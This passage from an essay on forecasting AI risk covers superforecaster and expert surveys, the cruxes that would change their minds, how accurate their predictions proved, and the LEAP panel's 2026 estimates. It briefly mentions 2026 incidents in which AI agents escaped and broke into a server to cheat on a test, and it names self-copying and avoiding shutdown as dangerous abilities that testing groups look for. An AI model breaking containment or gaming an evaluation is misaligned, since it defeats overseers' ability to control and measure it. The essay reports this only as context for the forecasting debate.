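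But even a representative sample cannot show whether individual researchers changed their minds unless the same people are surveyed again. Machine learning attracts many new researchers every year, and the field's average can move because newcomers expect rapid progress, even if their older colleagues have not changed their views.

### What would change a risk skeptic's mind?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, worked with 22 people for eight weeks. Half thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The other half were worried. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, so the skeptics were not a group of machine learning researchers.

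The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which skeptics and people concerned about AI risk read background material, argued in writing and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it. The skeptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they remained so far apart. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

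The researchers then looked for cruxes, events that might happen by 2030 and whose outcome would change people's estimates for 2100. For each possible crux, participants estimated the probability of the event, the probability of catastrophe if it happened, and the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. The average of the last two, weighted by the chance of each outcome, has to equal the participant's present estimate of catastrophe.

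The institute gives an example for each side to show how strong a good crux was:

| | Skeptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of the event by 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 3.37% | 6.2% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.41% | 29.7% |

The skeptic's estimate would more than triple if her event occurred. The concerned participant's event would be reassuring, such as a success in alignment research. The researchers compared each such event, or crux, with an imaginary oracle who reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe. At least half of each group had a crux that was 5 to 10% as informative as the oracle. The two examples fit that range if we measure uncertainty by entropy, since learning whether the event occurred would remove, on average, about 9% of the skeptic's uncertainty and about 5% of the concerned participant's.

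A skeptic's current estimate must also match the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold later, so no crux could be expected to change it much more. If she thought the evidence of the next few years would probably raise her estimate to 10%, she could not consistently keep it at 1% now. She can expect a large change only from an event she considers unlikely.

A second measure was how far a crux would bring the two sides together. The best crux by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%. The skeptics found theoretical arguments unconvincing but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. Progress on many other abilities and AI's near-term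 effects on the economy were not strong cruxes.

These skeptics had therefore indicated before reasoning models existed that better test scores would do little to change their risk estimates, because they already expected AI to become highly capable. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The groups differed over what would follow, with the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045 and the skeptics' at 2450.

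The agent escapes of 2026 are closer to the kind of demonstration the skeptics asked for than any mathematical proof is, although breaking into a server to cheat on a test is different from copying oneself or resisting shutdown. The 22 participants do not appear to have been asked about the escapes.

### Wrong about the olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute had run a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025 it could check 38 of the 172 questions. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across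 that result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the data do not show that those who underestimated AI also underestimated its dangers. The most and least accurate forecasters had broadly similar views of what might happen by 2100.

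This finding has two weaknesses. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, hydrogen prices and carbon capture, on which forecasters tended to expect too much progress, so overall accuracy doesn't measure how well anyone understood AI. The groups' scores were also very close, which left little variation for detecting a correlation. The result is a good reason not to dismiss someone's risk estimate because they failed to predict the olympiad medal, but it is not evidence that the estimate was sound.

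One group that was very worried about AI forecast its progress well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research in 2025 were mostly right. That supports their sense of the pace of progress, but a year of benchmark scores can't test their beliefs about extinction.

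### How crowds fall behind

Forecasts of the Riemann proof lagged even further behind events. Around November 2025, a list on Metaculus' *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* gave December 2059 as the projected date for a solution by anyone, based on 21 forecasters. By July 2026 the site's projection had moved to the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement that November it was 2035.

Some of the error arises because many forecasters on such sites don't update their numbers, as Mowshowitz points out. Suppose 11 of 21 people said 2050 two years ago and never came back, while the other ten now say 2028. The simple median is still 2050. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mowshowitz guesses that forecasters really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035 but much later than 2026, so most of them were probably surprised as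 well as slow to update.

Within about a week of the proof, a prediction market's probability that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion on the new figure.

Experts similarly misjudged timing. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes about a year after the survey closed, which was evidently sooner than most of the experts had expected.

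### The expert panel in 2026

LEAP surveys the same pool of people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than that.

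Both groups changed their minds, but only slightly. The superforecasters, who had been more cautious than the experts, revised their forecasts about twice as much.

In the same wave, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts would give AGI an even chance of arriving by roughly the late 2050s.

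The gap between this and AI Impacts' 2047 may not mean that experts have become more skeptical since 2023, because the respondents are very different. Of the 277 experts listed in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 157 were economists or staff at policy institutes. LEAP's panelists were also predicting when most of their fellow panelists would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it did. Questions of that type have caused confusion before. Critics objected that the institute that runs LEAP had reported forecasts of what share of panelists would choose each 2030 scenario as if they were the scenarios' probabilities, and it corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

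The panel's shorter-term forecasts were already close to being met while the survey was open. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

The ninth wave, from May and June 2026, dealt with risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Panelists answered once for a world in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and once for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work:

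| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts, unlike LeCun, think the risk depends heavily on how capable AI becomes and how soon. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. As a rough illustration, suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100 and treats the two worlds as the only possibilities. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 10% to 60%, her estimate of catastrophe should rise from 2.8% to 6.8%.

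The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters can therefore be more pessimistic than experts about a disaster on this scale, even though those in the 2023 study thought an existential one extremely unlikely.

It is unknown whether panelists have raised their estimates of catastrophe, because the institute has published only one set of answers to this question. It collected those answers before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next wave, which asked about AI's benefits.
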